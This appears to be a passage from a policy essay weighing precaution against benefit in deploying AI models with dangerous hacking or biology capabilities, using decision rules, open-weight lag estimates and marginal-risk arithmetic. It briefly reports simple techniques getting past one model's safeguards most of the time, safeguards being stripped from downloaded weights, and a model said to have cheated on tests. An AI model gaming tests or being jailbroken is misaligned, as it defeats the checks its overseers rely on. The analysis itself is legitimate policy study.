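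A probability doesn't settle the matter either, because people may trust it too little. Hopster discusses a puzzle raised by J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson about how to combine a probability with doubt about its source. For example, a climate projection might give an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model behind it might be inadequate. Hopster thinks the puzzle can be solved for climate policy. Expert forecasts of catastrophic harm from AI present the same puzzle. For AI, a well-supported estimate of 1% may be a better reason for precaution than a poorly supported one of 20%.

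Requiring a plausible mechanism makes precaution usable, but it leaves out some harms that nobody foresees. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) cites work by Andy Stirling and David Gee on harms that came as surprises, including the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the human disease linked to infected cattle. A rule that applies only after somebody has described a mechanism comes too late to prevent the first of these harms.

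### Whether a harm can be impossible to estimate

Taken literally, the claim that nobody can estimate a harm response is almost always false, because anyone can name a number. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, add that any choice implies a probability. In the running example, expected harm equals the benefit when the harmful case has a probability of one in three, since 30 × 1/3 = 10. A developer that cares about expected results and withholds the model is acting as if the probability were higher than one in three. On the Bayesian view, the developer would do better to state its number and let others criticise it.

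The philosopher Greg Bognar argues against precaution. He recommends treating outcomes as equally probable when no evidence separates them, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. He says this gives the same answers as the best-known worst-case principle wherever that principle applies, and also works in other cases. The two methods agree in the running example. Equal chances of 0 and 30 give an expected harm of 15, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so the developer should withhold.

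But the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Harm might be zero because few people attack, because defences hold or because the damage is trivial. If these count as three separate cases, the harmful case has a probability of one in four. Expected harm then falls to 7.5 and full deployment comes out best under the same method, although nobody has learned anything new about the harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of mistake the tuxedo fallacy, meaning treating an uncertain situation as if it were a casino with known odds.

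A careful Bayesian would use what is known about attackers and defences instead of dividing the chances equally. But an expert who puts the probability of the harmful case at 1% should still release the model, while an equally careful one who puts it at 50% should withhold it. This suggests a more defensible premise, which is that credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point and the available evidence can't bring them together. The earlier calculation used invented but not absurd assumptions about biological attacks and produced estimates that differed by a factor of 10,000, and a range that wide will often include the break-even point.

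The two experts' estimates won't always lead to different decisions. If the possible harm were 30,000 instead of 30, the break-even probability would be one in 3,000, and both experts would withhold the model. If the possible harm were 12, the break-even probability would be 83%, and both would release it. The developer doesn't need a special rule for ignorance in either case, because expected value gives a clear answer even with very poor estimates. The precautionary argument matters only between these cases, where the experts' estimates lead to different decisions.

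### Reasoning from the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities and must care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees. The rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes considered must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The exact probabilities matter much less when a person has little to gain above the guaranteed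 level and could fall to an intolerable one.

These conditions hold fairly well for one AI decision, which is whether to keep the biology safeguards on Fable 5, the public model that reroutes some risky requests to another model. Suppose Anthropic considered removing them. Nobody can say how many people would then attempt an attack or how often they would succeed. The worst outcome, a pandemic, is unacceptable, and it is realistic enough to take seriously because Anthropic thinks a model of the same class without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The condition about gains holds because the safeguards cover a narrow set of requests and leave the rest of the model available to everyone. It would no longer hold if the safeguards also blocked a large share of vaccine research.

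The decision whether to keep Mythos Preview entirely inside Anthropic in April 2026 does not meet the conditions. The probabilities were just as unclear and the harm was realistic. But the gains above the minimum were large, because outside defenders could use the model to repair widely used software. Withholding it also did not guarantee an acceptable result, since attackers might have found the same flaws by other means. It is also debatable whether the likely harm was unacceptable in Gardiner's sense. Societies already live with cybercrime that costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, although an attack that disabled hospitals or power grids would be harder to accept.

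The answer changes if the cautious option is to give access to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing. Moving from Glasswing to general release offered a smaller gain than moving from no access to Glasswing, so the condition about gains is easier to meet. Gardiner's conditions can therefore support keeping a model from the public without supporting the lowest available level of deployment.

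Some philosophers doubt that Rawls's reasoning applies to real policy. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that Rawls designed a thought experiment with a single decision-maker, two well-defined options and no chance to revise the choice. Climate policy has none of these features. A company deciding how to deploy its own model comes closer, because it controls access and can describe its options fairly precisely. Unlike Rawls's decision-maker, it can usually withdraw access later, although it can't undo an attack or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

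*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches common intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. These practices don't form a scale from weak to strong, and neither does much of what AI developers do. A developer can combine different precautions, such as vetting, monitoring and the ability to cut off a user, without moving along a single line from more to less deployment.

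Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a milder replacement for worst-case reasoning. Under expected value, each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Buchak would allow worse outcomes to count for more than that and better ones for less, while still giving every outcome some weight. In one of her examples, an outcome better than the alternative counts by the square of its probability. If q is the probability of the harmful case in the running example, the value of deployment is then

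V(x) = −20x + (1 − q)² · 30x

This is positive only if q is below about 18%, compared with 33% under expected value. The developer becomes much more cautious but will still deploy if harm is unlikely enough.

Buchak also argues for caution when choosing on behalf of others. People may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept, so someone who doesn't know another person's attitude should presume it is as cautious as a reasonable attitude can be. This fits AI well because most of the people an attack would harm have no say in the release. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) concludes that aversion to risk supports precaution better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. If that is right, the main reason for a limit is how bad the outcomes could be, and that reason might remain even if the probabilities were known.

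### Objections to strong precaution

Sunstein's main objection is that strong precaution forbids every option. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that prohibits all risky steps "condemns the very steps that it requires". For Mythos Preview, it would prohibit releasing the model because criminals might use it, and prohibit withholding the model because flaws might remain unrepaired. It would also prohibit Project Glasswing, since a partner might leak access. People can follow such a principle only by ignoring some of the risks.

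The usual reply is that this objection describes an unusually crude version of the precautionary principle. Most versions apply only to severe and plausible harms, and acting and not acting are seldom equally dangerous. The four-premise argument has these restrictions, so the objection doesn't apply when only release could plausibly cause a catastrophe. When withholding could plausibly cause one too, both options have an unacceptable worst case, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

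Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a more formal objection. He proves that a minimal precautionary rule conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. In the version that Boyer-Kassem analyses, outcomes are either fatal or non-fatal, and the decision-maker knows only roughly how likely they are. Four requirements then lead to a contradiction:

- Precaution: if two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes whose likelihood is not negligible, prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to have one.
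- Trade-off: some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for a shift from a better non-fatal outcome to a worse one.
- Dominance: don't prefer an act if another does at least as well in every possible situation.
- Ordering: rank all the acts consistently.

Peterson concludes that precaution is the requirement we should give up. Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its assumptions. The proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which is often missing in the cases where people most want precaution. Its trade-off requirement also assumes that ordinary gains can make up for a higher chance of disaster, which many defenders of precaution deny.

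Boyer-Kassem also objects that the formal rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a team repairing a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose that one method would kill the team in any of five situations, each with a probability of 6%, and another would kill it in a single situation with a probability of 12%. The first method's total risk is 30%, two and a half times the second's. But the rule favors the first method because 6% is less than 12%, a result no sensible defender of precaution would accept.

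Peterson answered in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), though he does not claim to have proved that precaution is coherent. The exchange shows that anyone who holds a strict version, which rejects all trade-offs, must refuse even an enormous ordinary benefit if it slightly increases the likelihood of catastrophe, provided that the likelihood isn't negligible. Few people live by such a rule. The four-premise argument avoids this problem by requiring that the losses from precaution be acceptable, but its defenders must then explain what makes a loss acceptable.

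Steel answers the charge of incoherence by building the restrictions into the principle. His version has three parts. First, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. Second, any specific rule must state a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule must not also recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

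Steel finds a suitable rule by setting a safety target and then choosing the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Suppose the target is to avoid a major attack on hospitals. If any imaginable path to such an attack counts as evidence, the rule recommends against both releasing Mythos Preview and withholding it, so the standard has to rise. Requiring evidence for each step of the path still may not favour complete withholding, because attacks through unrepaired flaws are also well documented. Access for vetted defenders has a better chance of passing, since it addresses the dangers of both releasing and withholding the model.

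Consistency is easier to achieve for the biology safeguards on Fable 5, because no comparably documented path leads from them to a catastrophe. Efficiency then favours the narrowest safeguards that meet the safety target, and a developer that withheld the whole model would have to show that those safeguards are not enough. Steel's version of the precautionary principle answers Sunstein by comparing precautions with the dangers they create, and that comparison often supports a level of deployment above the minimum.

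### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence can't settle whether a capability is harmful, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If its harm hasn't been measured, the capability is released when critics must prove harm, but limited to minimum deployment when the developer must prove safety. Statisticians can describe the two possible mistakes, a false alarm and a missed danger, but which is worse is a moral question.

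The moral case for placing the burden on developers starts from who gains and who loses. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that climate change largely benefits the people who take the risk and endangers others who already lack basic protection. AI is partly similar, since a developer earns revenue from wider access, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. The philosopher Stephen John argues that governments have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits. That reasoning is less convincing when the lost benefit is itself protection from harm, as when a hospital that had no say in the decision is left with vulnerable software because a model was unavailable.

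The burden of proof also affects what people find out. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri notes that a company that must show safety has an incentive to gather information, whereas a company that can proceed until others prove harm may prefer not to. This matters for AI because developers control the models and can pay for trials. But a developer can't measure everything in the harm response. If it had to prove how many people would attempt a biological attack, the limit could become permanent however carefully it tested its model.

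Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof. Critics would first provide some evidence of possible serious harm, and the proponent would then supply specified information to gain approval. For an AI model, critics might describe how the harm could occur and give evidence for the main steps. The developer might then run uplift trials of adequate size and test the model against active defences, with the government contributing what it knows about attackers. Nobody would have to prove complete safety. How strong the proof should be is partly a legal question, but a standard that no evidence could meet amounts to a ban.

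### Precaution in the debate over AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the broadest legal argument for precaution. It argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, this principle obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if the argument is right, states could meet this duty with audits, security rules or licences, so it is much weaker than a duty to hold deployment at the minimum.

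Their starting point, that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, is also too weak to meet Hopster's requirement, since experts could say the same of many far-fetched dangers. They support it with a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is better evidence than the bare possibility of harm, but like the later expert forecasts, it records opinion and doesn't establish a mechanism.

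European regulation gives precaution a more limited role. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment of a risk. The code concludes from this only that companies should take current trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks. It also says that precautions should be proportionate. Companies must assess severe risks and determine whether those risks are acceptable before putting a model on the market. This places part of the burden of proof on them, although they also write the criteria for what is acceptable.

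Opponents of precaution tend to worry about lost innovation. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the think tank ITIF, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) argue that policies based on speculative concerns will slow the development and adoption of AI. They prefer an "innovation principle", which holds that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk, so governments should encourage them and address specific problems if they occur. An article in *Communications of the ACM* similarly recommends "permissionless innovation", under which regulators mostly intervene after harm has happened.

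These arguments are persuasive for most uses of AI. A mistaken film recommendation does little damage, and the company can correct it. The arguments are weaker for a model that a developer has singled out because it passed a capability threshold, since the safety record of the average innovation is weak evidence about such a model. Acting after the event also requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to its cause and repair it. Investigators can seldom tell how much one model contributed to a cyberattack, and nobody can reverse the deaths from a pandemic.

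AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues more specifically that existing risk frameworks, which grew out of the precautionary principle, suit older AI systems better than large language models, and that regulators should deal with applications case by case. This proposal fits the finding that worst-case reasoning works for narrow biology safeguards but not for an entire model. It is harder to apply to hacking skills, because defenders who repair flaws and criminals who exploit them use the same ability to find them.

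### What an acceptable cost requires

The premise that minimum deployment avoids the worst outcome with acceptable downsides contains several claims, including that the limit works. A company can restrict its own model, but the worst outcome may still occur if attackers steal the model, it causes an accident during internal use, or a competitor releases something similar. In those cases, the company at most avoids contributing to the harm, which may matter morally but does not prevent the worst outcome.

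Minimum deployment must also carry no plausible risk of catastrophe, or worst-case reasoning will count against it too. The developer has to consider options between minimum deployment and general release, since a vetted programme or a narrow filter may prevent the same outcome and preserve more of the benefit.

The hardest part is deciding which drawbacks of a precaution are acceptable. The developer can't weigh them against the harm the precaution is expected to prevent, as one normally would, because the second premise is that nobody can estimate that harm. The developer has to judge them in some other way, for instance by asking whether the people who lose access could bear the loss even if the danger proved imaginary. Turner and Hartzell write that "even abstinence has a cost." Steigleder and colleagues find that arguments from catastrophe in climate ethics often assume that the remedy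 is well understood and has few drawbacks, when cutting emissions involves serious risks and conflicts of its own.

The loss also depends on how long the limit lasts. Keeping a model from the public for a month while defenders repair the worst flaws may lose little, but keeping it back for five years would lose five years of its benefits, and the original reason for the limit might no longer apply. Anyone who claims that the loss is acceptable therefore has to say for how long, and has to make the case again when that period ends.

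## Whether withholding a model is the safe option

The result of withholding a model is only partly known, although proponents of minimum deployment treat it as known. A developer that withholds a model knows that outsiders aren't using it to attack anyone, but doesn't know how many attacks it would have helped to prevent or how soon attackers will have something equally good.

The number of flaws found with a withheld model is little help in judging whether withholding it is the safe option. It is a poor measure of harm prevented, just as a hacking score is a poor measure of harm caused. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Criminals might never have found most of these flaws, and finding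 a flaw doesn't repair it. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reported in April that 99% of the flaws the model had found by then remained unpatched. Nobody knows how many more flaws a wider group of defenders would have found and repaired.

### What a limit costs defenders and researchers

Security workers lose most from a limit on hacking skills, because they need the same skills as attackers. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe the effect on their security firm, Hacktron, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They can plan around it when a public model such as Fable openly refuses security work, but they find it harder to cope when a model gets worse at a task without notice and they can't tell why. They have therefore begun testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

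The security researcher Joshua Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that the limit on Mythos kept the best model from defenders just as attackers gained a nearly equal one, GLM-5.2, that they can run in secret. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who formerly worked on export controls, similarly argue that restricting American models without a plan for foreign equivalents handicaps American defenders and does not slow the spread of the capability.

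Vetted access reduces this loss but distributes the benefit unequally. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. Smaller organisations also took part, but most organisations had to wait. A small hospital still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but no Glasswing partner will inspect the booking system that a local contractor wrote for it. The developer also decides which competitors get help. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the programme left out OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

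Some safety research requires a model's weights, so withholding the weights also prevents outside researchers from doing that work, even if the developer lets them use the model through its own servers.

### Whether harm from release should count for more

If causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, attacks carried out with a released model count for more than attacks that a withheld model would have stopped. The distinction is less clear here than when a factory poisons a river, because the harm also depends on an attacker's decision. It is weaker still when the developer already knows about a specific flaw, since keeping quiet about a flaw in a hospital's software is harder to excuse than declining to sell the hospital a product.

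Reversibility is a better reason to treat withholding and release differently. A developer can lift a limit at any time, and can usually cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can monitor. Withholding can also have permanent effects. Nobody can undo a breach that a repair would have prevented, and defenders can't recover a head start once attackers have caught up.

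Victims of an attack mostly have no say in the developer's decision, whether the attack used a released model or exploited a flaw that a withheld model would have found. But the developer profits from a release, so outsiders have more reason to distrust its judgement that a release is safe than its judgement that a limit is necessary.

These considerations justify giving extra weight to harm from release, but not ignoring the harm from withholding. In the running example, doubling the weight on harm from release lowers the break-even probability of the harmful case from one in three to one in six, since 2 × 30 × 1/6 = 10. A developer that puts the probability at 10% should still release the model.

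### Marginal risk and the length of a lead

A release has little marginal risk if most of the people who would misuse the model already have something equivalent. For the same reason, withholding the model then achieves little. A simple relation combines the two points:

harm averted = h · u · T

Here h is the monthly harm a general release would cause if nobody had a substitute, u is the share of would-be attackers who have none, and T is the number of months until those attackers can get an equivalent. The relation assumes that all attackers do equal damage and that the limit stops having any effect once an equivalent is available.

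Suppose the harm of 30 and the benefit of 10 in the running example each cover one year. In the harmful case, h is 2.5 a month, and the benefit is about 0.83 a month. The table compares a three-month lead with a seven-month lead, assuming that honest users have no substitute until the lead ends.

| | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted if 80% of attackers have no substitute | 6 | 14 |
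| Harm averted if 20% of attackers have no substitute | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Benefit lost | 2.5 | 5.8 |

A longer lead raises all three figures in proportion, so it makes the decision more important without changing which choice is better. The better choice depends on who has substitutes for the model. In the harmful case, withholding is better if most attackers have no substitute, but it causes more loss than it prevents if most of them have one. The latter is quite possible, because criminals can use resold access or foreign models that a bank's lawyers would forbid its staff to use.

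The relation leaves out any repairs that vetted defenders make during the lead, and these repairs continue to prevent harm after attackers have an equivalent. If repairs made in the first three months prevented later harm of 3, the total harm averted in the less favourable case would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, more than the 2.5 lost.

The repairs have to reach users, however. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build working attacks from security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered. A head start is worth less if attackers can learn about each flaw from its repair before users have the update.

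### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the substitutes that matter most for attackers, because nobody can monitor or cut off their users. Estimates of how far they lag behind closed models depend on what is compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

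Estimates of the gap in hacking skills are mostly longer. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate for GLM-5.3. Another test suggests a gap of about eight months. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks set by the security company Irregular at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models began making similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and GLM-5.3 came out the following August.

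The head start for Mythos Preview was shorter than Anthropic had expected. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. On 29 September, less than six months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, and named GLM-5.3. Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as dangerous deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes it, but the Firefox experiment supports the description.

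A closed rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had appeared much sooner. CFR's article relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind, yet AISI tested both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April and found that they made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that the two performed about equally on a range of tests. GPT-5.5 was a substitute mainly for honest users, since OpenAI could block attackers and give vetted defenders more freedom. The lead can therefore be a few weeks for honest users and several months for attackers.

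Test scores can also make an open-weight model seem closer to a restricted model than it is. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. SC Media reports that GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw, although Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. A developer limiting a model because it can produce working attacks should measure its lead by that skill.

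After an equivalent model is released, the share of attackers without a substitute will probably fall over weeks or months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, is about 1.5 terabytes and that most people who download it can't run it. They can rent access from a cloud company, and Saxe expects criminals to set up a black market in such services.

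These estimates suggest that limiting a model with strong hacking skills can hold back many attackers for roughly four to eight months. Raschka's general figure suggests about three months, but it counts from a closed model's public release, and the developer may have had the model privately for some time before that. The lag could also grow. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described an estimate of up to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models that they allegedly use for training.

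A developer that limits a model for two years because of one capability will therefore spend most of that time withholding something attackers can get elsewhere. But if it applies a new limit to each new model, it can keep the most advanced abilities out of their reach for a few months.

### When every developer reasons from substitutes

Marginal risk correctly describes what one release adds when everything else stays the same. Its critics worry about several developers using it to justify their decisions. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and harm will be 30 units whether one or both release. If each expects the other to release, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no harm, yet together they cause 30 units of harm that neither counts.

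A developer can also help create the substitute it later cites. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Claude models, probably including Fable. If so, Anthropic's release of Fable shortened the wait for an open-weight competitor. Treating that competitor's arrival as independent of the release would understate the harm from releasing Fable and the value of limiting the next model.

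Mowshowitz also criticizes the common argument that American companies should remove the safeguards from their own models because a strong open-weight model is available. He mocks this as "genie is out of the bottle, so release the bigger genie". He estimates that the open-weight Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. An open-weight equivalent of a closed model from April can justify lifting the limit on that model, but not on one from September.

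A substitute may also differ in how easily people can misuse it, which a comparison of capability alone would miss. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those on Claude models. Releasing a model with strong safeguards might therefore add little harm where GLM-5.3 is already available, while removing those safeguards would add more.

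Despite these criticisms, marginal risk is the right measure of a decision's effect, provided that the calculation covers everything the decision-maker controls and everything its decision leads others to do. Ignoring substitutes would keep useless limits in place. The two companies in the example can't solve their problem separately, because a company that holds back alone prevents none of the harm of 30. A government with power over both should count the full 30 and restrict both. If a third company abroad has already published the same model, even that government can prevent little.

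### Restraint by one developer

A developer that withholds a model may also lose users to competitors that don't. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used the leading American and Chinese models about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese models tripled, which would put the Chinese share of their combined use at about 64%. The article gives unpredictable access to American models as one reason, but the Chinese models were also much cheaper.

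A limit could increase harm if users move to a model with weaker safeguards. The added harm is more likely to come from ordinary users making careless mistakes than from determined attackers, who would have looked for the least guarded model anyway.

Competition also makes restraint harder to maintain. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) concludes that without outside verification and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to override voluntary limits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese companies pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security risks. Politicians can also cite this competition to oppose limits in general. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the White House adviser David Sacks responded to Kimi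 K3 by arguing that the United States can't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

But rivals don't always ignore another company's restraint. Axios also reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. By late September anyone could download the model, so this precaution delayed open access by weeks at most. Still, the example suggests that companies can copy a rival's limit, at least when they give up little by doing so.

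Developers can share information to try to avoid being the only ones holding back. In November OpenAI published measurements of its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as accepting that this gives competitors a clearer view of the company. Pachocki hoped that publishing the measurements would help the industry agree on shared safety measures and on how to pace development. Such figures might let companies check that others are slowing down too, although they cover only one stage of training and are hard to compare between companies.

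### Preparing to respond instead of estimating the harm

If nobody can estimate the harm and a limit lasts only months, a government might do better to prepare for the harm directly. Mengesha and colleagues propose doing this through capability-based planning, a method defence and disaster agencies already use. "Capability" here means something a government can do in a crisis, such as shutting down a data centre, rather than something a model can do.

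Planners first collect varied scenarios without asking how likely each one is. For each scenario, they judge whether a given government action would apply, whether officials could carry it out in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well the action would work and how much it would harm others. A government can use the results to find actions that help in many scenarios or are indispensable in the worst ones.

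Britain's experience with pandemics shows why planners might avoid relying on predictions. Influenza topped the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not prepare for a virus that people spread before showing symptoms. An agency that had planned how to trace and isolate people in many kinds of outbreak might have coped better with Covid-19.

The AI version is at an early stage. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 government actions, each at most twice, and don't rely on the resulting rankings. In most cases they judged that a government couldn't act in time unless it had prepared. Governments looked somewhat better prepared for biological and cyber crises, because existing agencies could already carry out several of the actions.

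Preparation changes how much deployment is reasonable. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that uses AI in its own operations and chooses how widely to do so (a) and how much to spend on security (d):

profit = (θ + μ)a − a²/2 − [a/(a + d)] · λaθ − d

θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the firm is to use it, and λ is how much damage a breach does, which good containment reduces. The third term is the expected loss from breaches. If the firm spends the best amount on security, and λθ is at least 1, its best level of use is

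a = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

With θ = 4 and μ = 2, cutting λ from 2.25 to 1 raises the best level from 1 to 3. Choi adds that harm to outsiders lowers the level that is best for society. A developer releasing a model to the public faces a different problem, but the effects should run in the same direction. When hospitals can restore their systems within hours, each attack does less damage and a wider release becomes easier to justify.

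Preparation can't fully replace a limit, partly because it takes time. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and limiting closed models makes that time available. Governments may also need to restrict deployment in a crisis. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only actions that would decisively stop a crisis, containing a model's deployment ranked highest, in 32% of scenarios. A government can't contain a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

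A government that prepares must still judge whether its response would work, and roughly estimate the likely harm to decide how much to spend. For cyberattacks, it can test much of this through exercises, and a limit could reasonably end once critical organisations have shown that they can repair flaws and recover quickly. For a pandemic, vaccines and treatments would arrive after many people had died, so even a good response would justify only a much smaller relaxation of the biology safeguards.

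## How much deployment different decision rules allow

To choose a deployment level, a developer needs a decision rule as well as a comparison of the model's danger with the benefits lost by withholding it. The developer applies the rule to a list of its options and their possible results. In the running example, the net result is 10x if the model is harmless and −20x if it is harmful. Maximin, expected value and minimax regret give different deployment levels for these numbers.

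### The running example under each rule

Maximin chooses x = 0, the only level with no possible loss.

Under expected value, the answer depends on q, the probability of the harmful case. The expected net result is

(1 − q) · 10x − q · 20x = (10 − 30q)x

When the probability of harm, q, is below the break-even value of one in three, the expected net benefit grows with the deployment level x, so full deployment (x = 1) is best. When q is above one in three, the developer should not deploy at all (x = 0), and at exactly one in three all levels are equally good. A small increase in q can therefore change the best choice from full deployment to none.

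Minimax regret needs no probability. Regret is the gap between the result a developer gets and the best result it could have had, had it known the truth. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) applies the rule to a planner who divides a population between a familiar treatment with a known result and a new one for which the planner knows only the best and worst possible results. In the running example, withholding the model is the familiar treatment, deploying it is the new one, and x is the share of people who get it.

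- If the model is harmless, full deployment would have been best, with a result of 10. The developer gets 10x, so its regret is 10 − 10x.
- If the model is harmful, no deployment would have been best, with a result of 0. The developer gets −20x, so its regret is 20x.

Raising x lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

10 − 10x = 20x, which gives x = 1/3

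| Deployment level | Net result if harmless | Net result if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 3.3 | −6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1/2 | 5 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | −20 | 20 |

Manski gives a general formula. If U and L are the best and worst possible results of giving everyone the new treatment, and W is the result of giving it to nobody, then

share = (U − W) ÷ (U − L)

Here that is (10 − 0) ÷ (10 + 20), or one third. Manski compares this to an investor who buys both stocks and bonds, and so is sure to make some mistake but avoids putting everything into the worse investment. In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, Manski (2005) proves that minimax regret always splits the population between two treatments if either could be better, under the mild condition that regret changes smoothly with the split.

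### When the possible harm grows

Now let the benefit of full deployment be b and the largest possible harm D. Then U is b, W is 0 and L is b − D, so the formula becomes

x = b ÷ (b − (b − D)) = b/D

This applies when D is larger than b. Otherwise deployment can't produce a net loss, and the developer should deploy fully.

At x = b/D, the worst possible harm is D · b/D, which equals b. Minimax regret therefore lets a developer deploy until the worst possible harm equals the benefit of full deployment. If that benefit is 10, the deployment level is 1/30 when the largest harm is 300 and 1/3,000 when it is 30,000. As D grows without bound, the level tends to zero, and minimax regret gives almost the same answer as maximin.

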